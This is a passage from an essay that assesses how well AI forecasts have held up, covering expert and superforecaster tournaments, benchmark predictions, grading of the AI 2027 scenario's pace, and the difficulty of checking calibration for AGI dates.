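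Alexander suspects that respondents give whatever number of years sounds right, such as "about six years" for a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, regardless of when they are asked. If AI first manages a task in 2023, that answer is only one year off when given in 2016 but five years off when given in 2022. If he is right, the success of the 2016 forecasts was partly luck. The answers fit his idea about halfway, because the typical date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys.

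Forecasts for individual tasks changed little after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors* reports that respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than those in 2022 for 21 of the 32 tasks and later dates for 11, with an average shift of one year.

### How the panels have done

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with results up to 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI later achieved.

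| Achievement | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' predictions were further from the actual results than the experts' on every question. The olympiad result surprised both groups most. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that every system failed the olympiad's hardest problem in 2025, but several had perfect scores a year later.

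General pessimism about technology can't explain these errors, because the same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The institute's newer panel, LEAP, has made similar mistakes about AI. Late in 2025 it forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

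This miss is less serious than it looks because the test had only 15 problems, according to a note below the article. The model solved five, and the panel expected it to solve about two. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get at least five right about one time in twenty, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a difference of about three problems is weak evidence that the experts were four years out.

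The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and 18 minutes below the experts'.

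The experts may have extended the trend sensibly but used its older, slower pace, which would explain their error. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, the average pace since 2019, it reaches 3.4 hours at the end of December, exactly the experts' median. Doubling every four months would take it to 6.4 hours.

Forecasters don't always guess too low. In another set of forecasts, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. The median was fairly close on two other benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. Some forecasters who missed on Cybench had argued that the test looked hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores.

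In the tournament too, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or that the present trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Unlike the panels, which underestimated progress, *AI 2027* overestimated it. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the quantities the group could measure at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, the group's estimate was closer to 75%.

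The percentage is about speed, and readers easily mistake it for the level that AI has reached. In essence it is

pace = actual progress since the start / progress predicted for the same period

Suppose that a scenario has the time horizon growing from one hour to eight in a year, which is three doublings, and that it really grows to four hours, which is two. AI has reached half of the predicted level, but its pace is two thirds, or 67%. (The numbers are invented.)

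The result depends heavily on the starting point. The group graded coding uplift at only 17%, but someone involved in the grading explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that most of the shortfall came from revising the estimate of the starting level. When the group wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its finding that AI tools could slow programmers down, and AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

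The assumed starting value can greatly change a forecast's grade. In an invented example, the scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, and the group now estimates 1.35. Progress is then 0.05 out of a predicted 0.3, or 17%. If uplift really started at 1.1, the same estimate gives progress of 0.25 out of 0.3, or 83%.

Other measures moved much faster. Company valuations and revenue together scored 80%, and revenue alone was ahead of the scenario. The overall figure of 65% averages very different speeds, so a different choice of measures would have changed it.

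If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event the scenario places in mid-2027, about 27 months after publication, would take 42 months and happen in autumn 2028. At 75%, it would take 36 months and happen in spring 2028. But progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over research, so the ratio is unlikely to stay constant. If AI speeds up research less than the scenario assumes, the world will fall further behind the scenario each year.

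The grade also measures the accuracy of the scenario rather than of its authors' best guess, and their median dates were already later than the scenario's. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he acknowledged that detail makes any forecast less likely to come true.

### What carries over to AGI

The failures of Simon and Good are a weak reason to push today's dates later, and the panels' failures are a weak reason to pull them earlier. Until AGI exists, the only AGI forecasts that can be proven wrong are those that predicted it too early. Someone who said in 1990 that AGI would come in 2150 may be wrong by more than a century, but nobody can know that yet. The record of failed AGI forecasts would therefore contain only dates that were too early, even if most forecasters had predicted dates that were far too late.

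Milestone forecasts can turn out too early or too late, which makes them better evidence about bias. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated how fast AI improves on tests. But to date AGI, a forecaster also has to judge how much of a job the tests leave out, and a good record of predicting benchmark scores is not evidence of skill at that. Someone could have predicted every 2025 score correctly and still be ten years wrong about AGI because learning on the job turned out to be harder or easier for AI than they expected.

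In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the short-term questions did not, as a group, have different views about long-term risks, including those from AI, than the other participants. Relying on the best short-term forecasters would therefore not have settled the disagreement about long-term risks.

Kokotajlo has the best-known record of predicting the course of AI in detail. Astral Codex Ten describes his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" as almost entirely right, with a few exceptions. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in 2024 and that AI would master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. This assessment comes from one of his co-authors, but the essay is public, so anyone can check it. His record is a reason to take his judgment about the next year or two seriously, but a weaker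 reason to trust his date for AGI, which depends on a feedback loop that had barely begun in 2021.

#### Calibration

The usual way to test a forecaster's probabilities is to check their calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. If 30 out of 50 such forecasts come true, instead of about 15, the probabilities are too low, and a reader can adjust the next one upwards.

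This takes many settled questions that are reasonably independent. The four AI results in the tournament are not independent enough, because unexpectedly fast progress in language models caused all of them. Prediction platforms have far more settled questions. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat a simple statistical rule in both groups, but by less on the AI questions (0.88 points against 1.25).

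AGI will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can check forecasters' calibration on that event alone. If Metaculus users give it a 45% chance before 2032 and it doesn't come, that won't show they were wrong. Similarly, McLau's 60% forecast was not necessarily bad just because the event didn't happen. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

#### Runs of revisions

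AGI forecasts can't yet be checked against an outcome, so people look at how they change. A long run of moves in one direction can mean that forecasters are reacting too slowly, but the runs are shorter than they seem. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the AI Impacts date for HLMI moved twice, from 2061 to 2060 and then to 2047. The fourth survey moved it again, to 2042. If each move were equally likely to be earlier or later, the first two would go in the same direction half the time, and all three would a quarter of the time.

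A well-calibrated forecaster can move their date later more often than earlier. Each uneventful month without AGI should push the forecast slightly later, and an occasional breakthrough should pull it much earlier. Eleven small moves later and one large move earlier may therefore be consistent with good calibration, if the moves cancel out over time. Checking this requires the size of each move as well as its direction.

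A run of revisions in one direction also doesn't show where the date will end up. Good kept moving his date later and never moved it far enough. Dates got earlier until the start of 2025, but a reader who subtracted a few more years to follow the trend would have seen most forecasters move their dates later within months. Alexander observes that optimists and pessimists each assume the other side is biased and correct the forecasts for that bias, though the forecasters have usually considered the same biases already.

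In 2030, the institute will settle one tournament question about AGI by checking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' figure by nine to one. If he hasn't, which both groups thought far more likely, the result will favour the superforecasters' figure by only 99 to 91, which would tell us almost nothing about which group is better at predicting when AGI will arrive.
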